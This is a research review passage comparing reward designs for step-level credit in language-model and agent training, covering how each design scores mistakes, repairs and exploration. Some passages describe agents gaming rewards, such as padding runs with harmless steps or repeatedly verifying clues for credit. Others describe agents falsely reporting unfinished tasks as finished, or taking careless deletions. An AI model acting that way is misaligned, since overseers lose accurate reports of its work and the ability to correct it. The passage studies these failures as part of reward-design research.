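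Li and colleagues tested how useful individual steps were in solutions that ended correctly, but they didn't measure recovery from mistakes. Deleting a step with a low progress score and letting the model continue reduced accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a high-scoring step. But when the model's chance of success was below 25%, even low-scoring steps raised it by 14 points. Some of that rise is expected because all these solutions ended correctly. The rise could also mean that the score undervalues steps that rescue the model from a bad position, as it does by design when a repair only restores earlier confidence.

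### SCOPE-RL

The other method, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *SCOPE-RL*, uses a judge and has two stages of training. In the first, the model gets sub-questions for problems it usually fails, and earns partial credit for answering them correctly in order. The second stage returns to the original problems. A wrong final answer earns 0. If the answer is right, GPT-4.1-mini divides the reasoning into steps and gives each one of five labels:

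| Label | Meaning | Penalty weight (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Makes real progress | none |
| Mechanical | Correct but routine calculation | 0.05 |
| Redundant | Repeats something already established | 0.20 |
| Reversion | Needlessly backtracks from correct work | 0.25 |
| Error | Contains invalid reasoning | 0.40 |

With *N* steps in total, the reward is

*Q* = (share of useful steps) × Π(1 − λ × share of steps with that label) × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 ln(*N* + 1))

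The product runs over the four labels other than "useful", and the last factor favors shorter solutions. Here are the rewards for some invented solutions with right answers:

| Solution | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight useful steps and two mechanical ones | 10 | 0.360 |
| The same, plus an error and a useful repair | 12 | 0.315 |
| The same ten steps, plus a five-step failed test labeled useful | 15 | 0.361 |
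| The same ten steps, plus a five-step failed test labeled redundant | 15 | 0.207 |

A repaired solution always scores higher than an unrepaired one that ends wrong, so the model is still rewarded for fixing its mistakes. How exploration is treated is less clear, because there is no label for a reasonable test that fails. The same dead end may lose none of the reward or over 40% of it, depending on how the judge labels it.

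It is also unclear how the judge treats a mistake that the model corrects. The training labels are described as counting invalid reasoning as an error even if the final answer is right. But the evaluation prompt, which Liu and colleagues used with a different judge, exempts mistakes that the model explicitly corrects. Human experts checked only whether that second judge could tell useful steps from the rest, and it agreed with them on 88% of steps. "Reversion" doesn't cover justified backtracking, and it made up only 0.6% to 2.1% of steps in five Qwen3.5 models.

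Most of the accuracy gain came before the judge was involved. After training on one mathematics dataset, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.8% with outcome rewards alone, 65.9% after SCOPE-RL's first stage and 66.4% after the second. The second stage mainly shortened answers, from 6,948 tokens to 5,815. Still, the penalties seem to have helped, since accuracy was only 60.9% when Liu and colleagues removed all four from the second stage. They didn't remove the error penalty by itself, so its contribution is unknown.

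Liu and colleagues didn't measure recovery either, but they counted how many problems the model solved at least once in 128 tries. During the second stage, that count fell from 14 of 15 to 12 on one half of AIME 2025 and from 14 to 13 on the other, while it stayed at 27 of 30 on AIME 2024. They attribute the loss to training that favors cleaner, shorter solutions over variety. The loss of three problems could be chance, but a model that had learned to avoid unpromising approaches would show the same pattern.

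Both methods could therefore have made models better at avoiding mistakes but worse at repairing the ones they still make, and average accuracy can't rule this out.

### Which recovered mistakes to charge for

A judge has good reason to charge a recovered mistake when the mistake did harm or easily could have, when the model already knew enough to avoid it, or when the model repeated something that had just failed. Deleting a folder without checking for a backup deserves a charge even if a backup turns up. Writing 17 × 4 = 58 also deserves one, but a small one if the model nearly always catches such slips. Opening the wrong menu a second time deserves a charge too.

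The same arguments don't justify penalizing a quick test whose result the model couldn't have known in advance. For example, opening an unfamiliar menu takes one click, changes nothing, and rules out one place to search. If a test runs long, a judge can fairly penalize its length, at the same rate as for steps that succeed. The arguments also don't justify marking a sound repair as wrong. The judge still needs to check that the repair is complete and that it fixes a real mistake, since agents sometimes "correct" work that was right.

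## Reward designs that separate repaired from unrepaired mistakes

A reward that penalizes a mistake but not its repair needs some way to recognize the repair. Some designs have a judge read the finished run and identify each correction. Others rely on the final result or on changes in the model's chance of success, without looking for corrections.

### Nine classes of step

SeekJudge, which Wan and colleagues built to judge computer-use agents, sorts each step of a finished run into one of nine classes. People set the score for each class.

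| Class | What the step does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes a sub-goal | +0.15 |
| Correct decision | Picks the right option where matching text isn't enough | +0.10 |
| Error correction | Reverses an earlier wrong action | +0.05 |
| Neutral | Follows the correct workflow | 0 |
| Off path | Takes a detour or follows a wrong strategy | −0.05 |
| Missed correction | Continues past a clear sign of a problem | −0.05 |
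| Meaningless | Repeats an action with a known result, to no purpose | −0.05 |
| Wrong action | Does something wrong that a later step uses or that spoils the result | −0.15 |
| False claim | Reports an unfinished task as finished | −0.15 |

Suppose an agent opens the wrong menu and then closes it. If the judge classes the first click as off path and the second as an error correction, the two scores cancel (−0.05 + 0.05 = 0). Suppose instead that the agent types a wrong number into a table, makes a chart from it, and then goes back and corrects the number. The wrong entry scores −0.15 and the correction scores +0.05, for a total of −0.10. Without the correction, the agent would lose 0.15 and probably fail the task.

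The first case assumes that the judge reads its prompt generously. The prompt describes an error correction as undoing "a specific prior error", and opening a menu that no later step uses doesn't count as a wrong action. A strict judge could class closing the menu as off path too, since an ideal agent would never have had to close it. The penalty for the harmless detour would then be 0.10, the same as for the repaired number.

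These penalties are small in training because the reward is the score for the whole run plus twice the average step score. A net loss of 0.10 in a 20-step run lowers the reward by 0.01. If the average is positive, a detour whose step scores sum to 0 also lowers the reward, because it adds steps to the average. In a ten-step run with two milestones and eight neutral steps, the step scores add 0.06 to the reward, and including the detour reduces that to 0.05. The score for the whole run may also fall, because it depends partly on how redundant the path was. If the average is negative, adding harmless steps brings it closer to 0, so a failing agent could raise its reward slightly by adding them.

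Wan and colleagues tested the step scores by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a computer-use model, to work with presentation software.

| Reward | Test success |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, from a fixed rule | 30.43% |
| Pass or fail, from SeekJudge | 35.94% |
| Graded score from SeekJudge | 33.62% |
| Graded score plus average step score | 38.84% |

The step scores added 5.2 percentage points to the graded score, but the result is only 2.9 points better than the same judge's pass or fail. Test success varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The 2.9-point gain over pass or fail could easily be chance.

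In another version, each step also received its own score directly. This changed test success by between −10.0 and +10.3 points across two models and three kinds of task, with no consistent gain. Both extremes came from operating-system tasks, and the test set had only 12 of those. The judge's errors may partly explain the poor result. One wrong verdict barely changes an average over 20 steps, but a misjudged correction takes the full penalty when each step gets its own score.

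### Scoring steps against a known answer

*ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. A language model first receives the question and the right answer and searches for the facts that connect them. Each step by the agent starts with a score of 1.0, so that reasonable exploration is not penalized. A judge then compares the step with the facts the model found and raises or lowers its score, within limits of 0 and 2.

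| What the step does | Change |
|---|---|
| Discovers or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the right answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

The judge's instructions distinguish exploring a wrong candidate from dismissing a clue. In one example, the answer is the skincare brand CeraVe. The agent scored 1.8 when it connected ceramides, a skincare ingredient, to the brand. Later it abandoned this evidence for a wrong candidate and scored 0.2. If it had then returned to CeraVe and verified the clue again, that step would have scored 1.8. The dismissal and the return would together have earned 2.0, the same as two ordinary steps.

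In the first stage of training, the model imitates recorded searches, and each step's score sets how strongly the model imitates it. An ordinary step has the neutral score of 1.0 and a weight of 1. A dismissal that scores 0.2 has a weight of 0.34, so the model still imitates it, but less. In the reinforcement learning stage, scores are normalized within a group. If the group's average is 1.1 and its standard deviation is 0.25, an ordinary step gets −0.4. It also receives a quarter of the next step's credit, so an exploratory step just before a discovery that scores 1.8 ends up at about +0.3. Exploration that leads nowhere stays negative, although the design was meant not to penalize it.

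The scoring could also reward unnecessary work. An agent can earn 0.4 by bringing up an implausible candidate and rejecting it, and the rubric doesn't limit how often the agent can verify the same clue. Lu and colleagues say their method suppresses redundant actions, but their rubric doesn't deduct points for them.

The same fine-tuned model reached 37.3% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, after further training with step scores, and 33.5% after training with GRPO using one reward per run. Gains on four other tests ranged from 2.0 to 5.0 points. Searches also grew longer than under ordinary GRPO. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of better exploration, although repeated checking would lengthen searches too. The method needs questions with a known answer. An agent that reaches the answer through different facts also gets less credit than one that follows the recovered clues.

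### Canceling part of the advantage

A developer can also compute an ordinary advantage for the whole run and then cancel it on selected steps. Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, do this for small models that analyze satellite data by writing code. The software environment flags the errors, such as crashed code, badly formatted output and broken task rules, so the method needs no judge. A successful run with *T* turns and *E* errors earns

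*R* = 10 − 0.1*T* − 0.25*E*

A failed run starts at −1 and can gain up to 1.45 for finding the right tools, reading their documentation and completing correct data steps. Recovered mistakes therefore lower the reward, but rarely enough for a successful run to score below a failed one.

In successful runs, the method then changes the advantage of individual turns:

| Turn in a successful run | Run above group average | Run below group average |
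|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 0 | Negative |
| Part of the recovery | Positive | 0 |
| Any other turn | Positive | Negative |

Suppose a run succeeds in 12 turns with two errors and earns 8.3. If the other three runs in its group each succeed in eight turns without errors and earn 9.2, its advantage is −1.73. The erroneous turns keep this penalty, and the recovery turns get 0. If the other three had all failed with equal scores, the advantage would be +1.73, and training would reinforce the recovery and ignore the errors.

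Ouyang and colleagues define the recovery as the turns that follow the last error and contribute to completing the task, so an agent that makes two separate errors gets no protection for correcting the first. Corrections in failed runs aren't protected either, and an error that triggers no message from the environment counts as ordinary work.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on 176 test tasks.

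| Training | Accuracy | Turns with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| Plus GRPO with outcome rewards | 58.5% | 10.3% |
| Plus GRPO with outcome rewards and protection | 61.9% | 8.0% |
| Plus GRPO with the graded reward | 63.1% | 7.7% |
| Plus GRPO with the graded reward and protection | 65.9% | 6.1% |

Protection added six solved tasks under outcome rewards and five under the graded reward. But with outcome rewards alone, a successful run can't fall below its group's average, so the rule that protects recoveries never applies. The six extra tasks must have come from not reinforcing errors, or from chance. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test the recovery rule by itself, and they trained on only 12 tasks.

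Their fine-tuning stage gives more direct evidence about recoveries. They kept mistakes, error messages and corrections in the training examples but did not train the model to imitate the mistakes. Accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 37.5% when the model also imitated the mistakes and 33.5% when it learned from error-free examples. Training on error-free examples also raised the share of turns with an error from 45.8% to 57.4%. A model that has never seen a recovery may repeat a failing action. However, the error-free examples also differed in that people had checked their code and a model had written the reasoning to match it.

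### Using the PRM only on failures

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu et al.) introduces Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which uses a PRM only when the final answer is wrong. Every part of a correct solution gets a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, VPPO finds the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8. The text before that step gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation.

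Here are the advantages for the four rollouts of 17 × 24 + 15 from earlier, assuming that all steps are equally long:

| Rollout | Before the first error | From the first error on |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean | +0.40 | |
| B: repaired | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| C: unrepaired | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| D: short failure | −0.10 | −0.60 |

B gets the same advantage as A, so training reinforces the repair but also the mistake, as outcome rewards would. For more capable models, Liu and colleagues recommend raising the −0.10 to 0, so that training never discourages a correct opening.

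VPPO doesn't credit repairs in failed solutions. Suppose the model corrects 58 to 68, gets 408, and then adds 15 incorrectly. The PRM stops at the original mistake, so the correct repair gets the same penalty as the incorrect addition. Outcome rewards would penalize that repair too, so the problem isn't new to VPPO. It is probably worst on hard questions, where most solutions fail and so most repairs are in failed solutions.

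The next table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. In the third column, the reward mixes the average PRM score with the outcome for every solution.

| Model | Outcome only | PRM average mixed in | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

All three models did worse with the PRM score mixed in than with outcome rewards alone, and better with VPPO. One would expect this if PRM scores do harm in successful solutions. But the two methods also assign credit and normalize rewards differently, and Liu and colleagues didn't count repairs. None of the three models wrote the long chains of thought in which repairs are most common.

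VPPO doesn't seem to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Given 128 tries at each AIME problem, models trained with VPPO solved 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with outcome rewards. But when the whole correct opening was rewarded, the models learned to split their work into many small steps, because a mistake then spoiled less of the text. Liu and colleagues countered this by leaving the last part of the opening unrewarded.

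One argument for rewarding correct openings rests partly on a test with 30 AIME 2025 questions. On eight of them, the model failed 32 times in a row but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. But the model got another 32 tries from each opening, possibly up to 1,024 extra attempts per question, so some of those successes might have come from trying more often.

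*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the average PRM bonus of the wrong solutions from each wrong solution's bonus. Bonuses of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, for example, become +0.2, 0 and −0.2. Wrong solutions therefore gain nothing on average from sounding fluent, but the better ones still rank higher.

### Letting outcomes set the price

SeekJudge's scores reflect what people think each kind of mistake should cost. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, estimate the cost from results instead. After each run, the agent reads its own work and the outcome, then lists each error with its type, its step and an exact quote. A program discards any entry whose quote doesn't match the step. A regression compares successful and failed runs of the same task and gives each error type *k* a coefficient *βₖ*, which is negative if the error goes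 with failure. The type's price is

*wₖ* = |*βₖ*| ÷ (largest |*β*| among the negative coefficients), or 0 if *βₖ* ≥ 0

If agents nearly always recover from opening the wrong drawer, runs with that error succeed about as often as runs without it, so its penalty is close to zero. This is in effect harm-based labelling applied to types of mistake instead of single steps.

To calculate a run's penalty, the method multiplies each error type's rate by its weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by a strength setting. It divides the penalty among the steps with errors and caps it so that a failed run can't outscore a successful one. For example, if a ten-step run contains one error with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of 0.05, and the strength is 0.5, the first error adds 0.05 to the penalty and the second adds 0.0025.

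Because each penalty is set by error type, an agent that repairs a normally fatal mistake gets the same penalty for it as one that doesn't, and the repair earns no separate credit. The regression also measures association, so an error that agents tend to make when they are already off track could get a high penalty without causing any failures.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 91.0%, compared with 71.6% for GRPO with outcome rewards from the same starting point. Part of the gain comes from a technique that compares actions taken in similar situations, which scored 80.6% without error penalties. On questions that need only a short search, the method scored 43.8%, below GRPO's 45.7%. Error penalties may add little on short runs because it is easier to tell which step caused a failure.

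The penalty for a mistake can also depend on how well the model handles the problem. In a design by He and colleagues, right thoughts in a correct solution earn a bonus and wrong ones receive an equal penalty. Both are largest when every solution in the group is correct and shrink as more of them fail. A recovered mistake is therefore penalized more heavily on a problem the model has mastered than on one it is still exploring.

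### Rewarding progress

Process advantage verifiers and meta reinforcement fine-tuning (2025) score a step by how much it changes the chance of success. As with potential-based shaping, the repair in the arithmetic example regains exactly the score lost on the mistake and on the sum that used it.

Progress scores also don't penalize failed exploration. In the earlier example of a model with a 50% chance of success, a test that reveals a better approach raises the chance to 90% and earns +0.40, while a test that reveals nothing leaves it at 50% and earns 0. Since the test reveals a better approach 30% of the time, its average reward is +0.12, equal to the real gain in the chance of success.

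To penalize slips more heavily when the model usually corrects them, a developer could use the stricter count from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, which gives no credit for such corrections. If every successful continuation after the slip corrects the 58, the count falls from 8/8 to 0/8 at the slip and returns to 8/8 at the repair, so the slip loses a full point and the repair restores it.

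The chance of success is hard to estimate. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that such methods need many attempts from the same state, which is impractical for robots because developers can't reset them at will. An agent working with live email accounts has the same limitation.

Some methods estimate progress without extra attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, includes SPA-RL, which trains a small network to estimate progress, and IGPO, which rewards an agent's step for information gain, measured by how much the step raises the model's own probability of the right answer. Lu and colleagues object that IGPO's score depends on the model's beliefs and shifts as training changes them.

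When resets are possible, training can compare continuations directly. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model finds the faulty step in a failed solution, returns to it and writes several new continuations. The paper reports that this method consistently beat standard GRPO and also beat resets to random steps.

The model learns different things depending on where it restarts. Restarting just before the slip lets it learn to avoid the mistake. If it restarts just after step 3, every continuation begins with the incorrect 58, so the only comparison is between repairing the error and leaving it. If five of eight continuations succeed, GRPO would give each successful repair an advantage of +0.77 and each failure −1.29, but it would not penalize the slip itself.

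### Full credit for repairs and extra credit for exploring

A reward design can reasonably give no penalty for a repaired mistake if the repair removes all of its effects. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains models to delete unsafe text as they write. The user sees only what remains, so the deleted text can't do harm.

| What the model writes | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe text throughout | +1.0 |
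| Unsafe text, deleted and replaced with a good continuation | +1.0 |
| Safe text that it needlessly deletes | −0.5 |
| Unsafe text that it leaves in | −1.0 |

Writing unsafe text and then deleting it earns no more reward than writing safe text from the start, so the scheme doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes. It also penalizes needless deletion. But it provides no incentive to get the text right the first time, and it wouldn't suit an agent whose mistakes have lasting effects.

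Rewarding exploration has had mixed results. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write research proposals. One version rewarded only the proposal. Another also scored each earlier action for opening a new direction and for contributing to the final text, so an action that opened a new direction could earn credit even if it contributed nothing to the text. The results show how often judges preferred a proposal to a reference, on originality in the first two columns and on predicted citations in the last two.

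| Agent | Originality, outcome only | Originality, with step rewards | Citations, outcome only | Citations, with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 56.3% | 61.6% | 29.9% | 26.2% |
| Simpler agent | 46.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 2.1% |

The main agent chooses how unconventional each action should be. The simpler agent has the same actions but no such setting, and its results collapsed when exploration earned a reward. Even the main agent covered a narrower range of research approaches with step rewards. Not penalizing exploration therefore seems safer than rewarding it.

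### The designs compared

| Design | The mistake | Its correction | Fruitless exploration | Result against outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | −0.15, or −0.05 for a detour | +0.05 | −0.05 per step | 38.8% against 35.9%, presentation tasks |
| ABSeeker | 0.2 for dismissing a clue | 1.8 for verifying it again | 1.0, which can be below average | 37.3% against 33.5%, BrowseComp |
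| RS-Claw-Evolution | Penalized or ignored in successes | Reinforced or ignored in successes, if it follows the last error | 0.1 per turn, plus 0.25 per flagged error | 65.9% against 58.5%, satellite data |
| VPPO | Reinforced in successes, penalized in failures | Same as the mistake | Reinforced in successes, penalized in failures after the first error | 35.4% against 33.7%, mathematics (4B base model) |
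| FAULT | Price of its type | No charge and no bonus | Free unless the agent reports it as an error | 91.0% against 71.6%, household tasks |
| Progress-based rewards | Loses the drop in the chance of success | Gains the rise | About 0 overall | Resets beat GRPO in reasoning |

These results suggest that step-level credit can improve on outcome rewards, but none of the experiments measured how often the trained models recovered from the same planted mistakes. The models could have improved by making fewer errors, as the falling error rate in *RS-Claw-Evolution* suggests, rather than by repairing more of them.

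### Luck, delay and missed errors

Designs that rely on how a run ended can fail to penalize reckless steps. If an agent carelessly deletes a folder and then restores it from a backup, SeekJudge could class the deletion as a detour and the restoration as a correction. The total would be 0, the same as for opening and closing a menu. Under ABSeeker's scoring, a wild guess that happens to match a clue can earn as much as a careful inference. VPPO reinforces every step of a run that succeeds by luck.

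FAULT is less prone to this problem because it averages over many runs. If careless deletions sometimes end in failure, their penalty can reflect that. But FAULT sets penalties only for error types with enough examples, which may leave out rare disasters. A separate check on irreversible actions, based only on what the agent knew when it acted, would fill this gap.

All of these rewards also depend on something that isn't available while an agent is working on a real task, such as the outcome, the right answer or a set of alternative continuations. Wan and colleagues do part of the judging during the run, which cut the overhead per round of interaction from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds. But the final classification happens only after the run ends, so it can't prevent mistakes such as emailing the wrong customer.

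Missed errors also reduce the average penalty. SeekJudge's trained 9-billion-parameter judge catches about a third of wrong steps, so a nominal penalty of 0.15 for a wrong action averages about 0.05. If the judge recognized every correction, the 0.05 it awards for each one would cancel the average penalty for the original mistake. In practice, openly corrected mistakes would probably receive a larger average penalty, because they are easier to detect.
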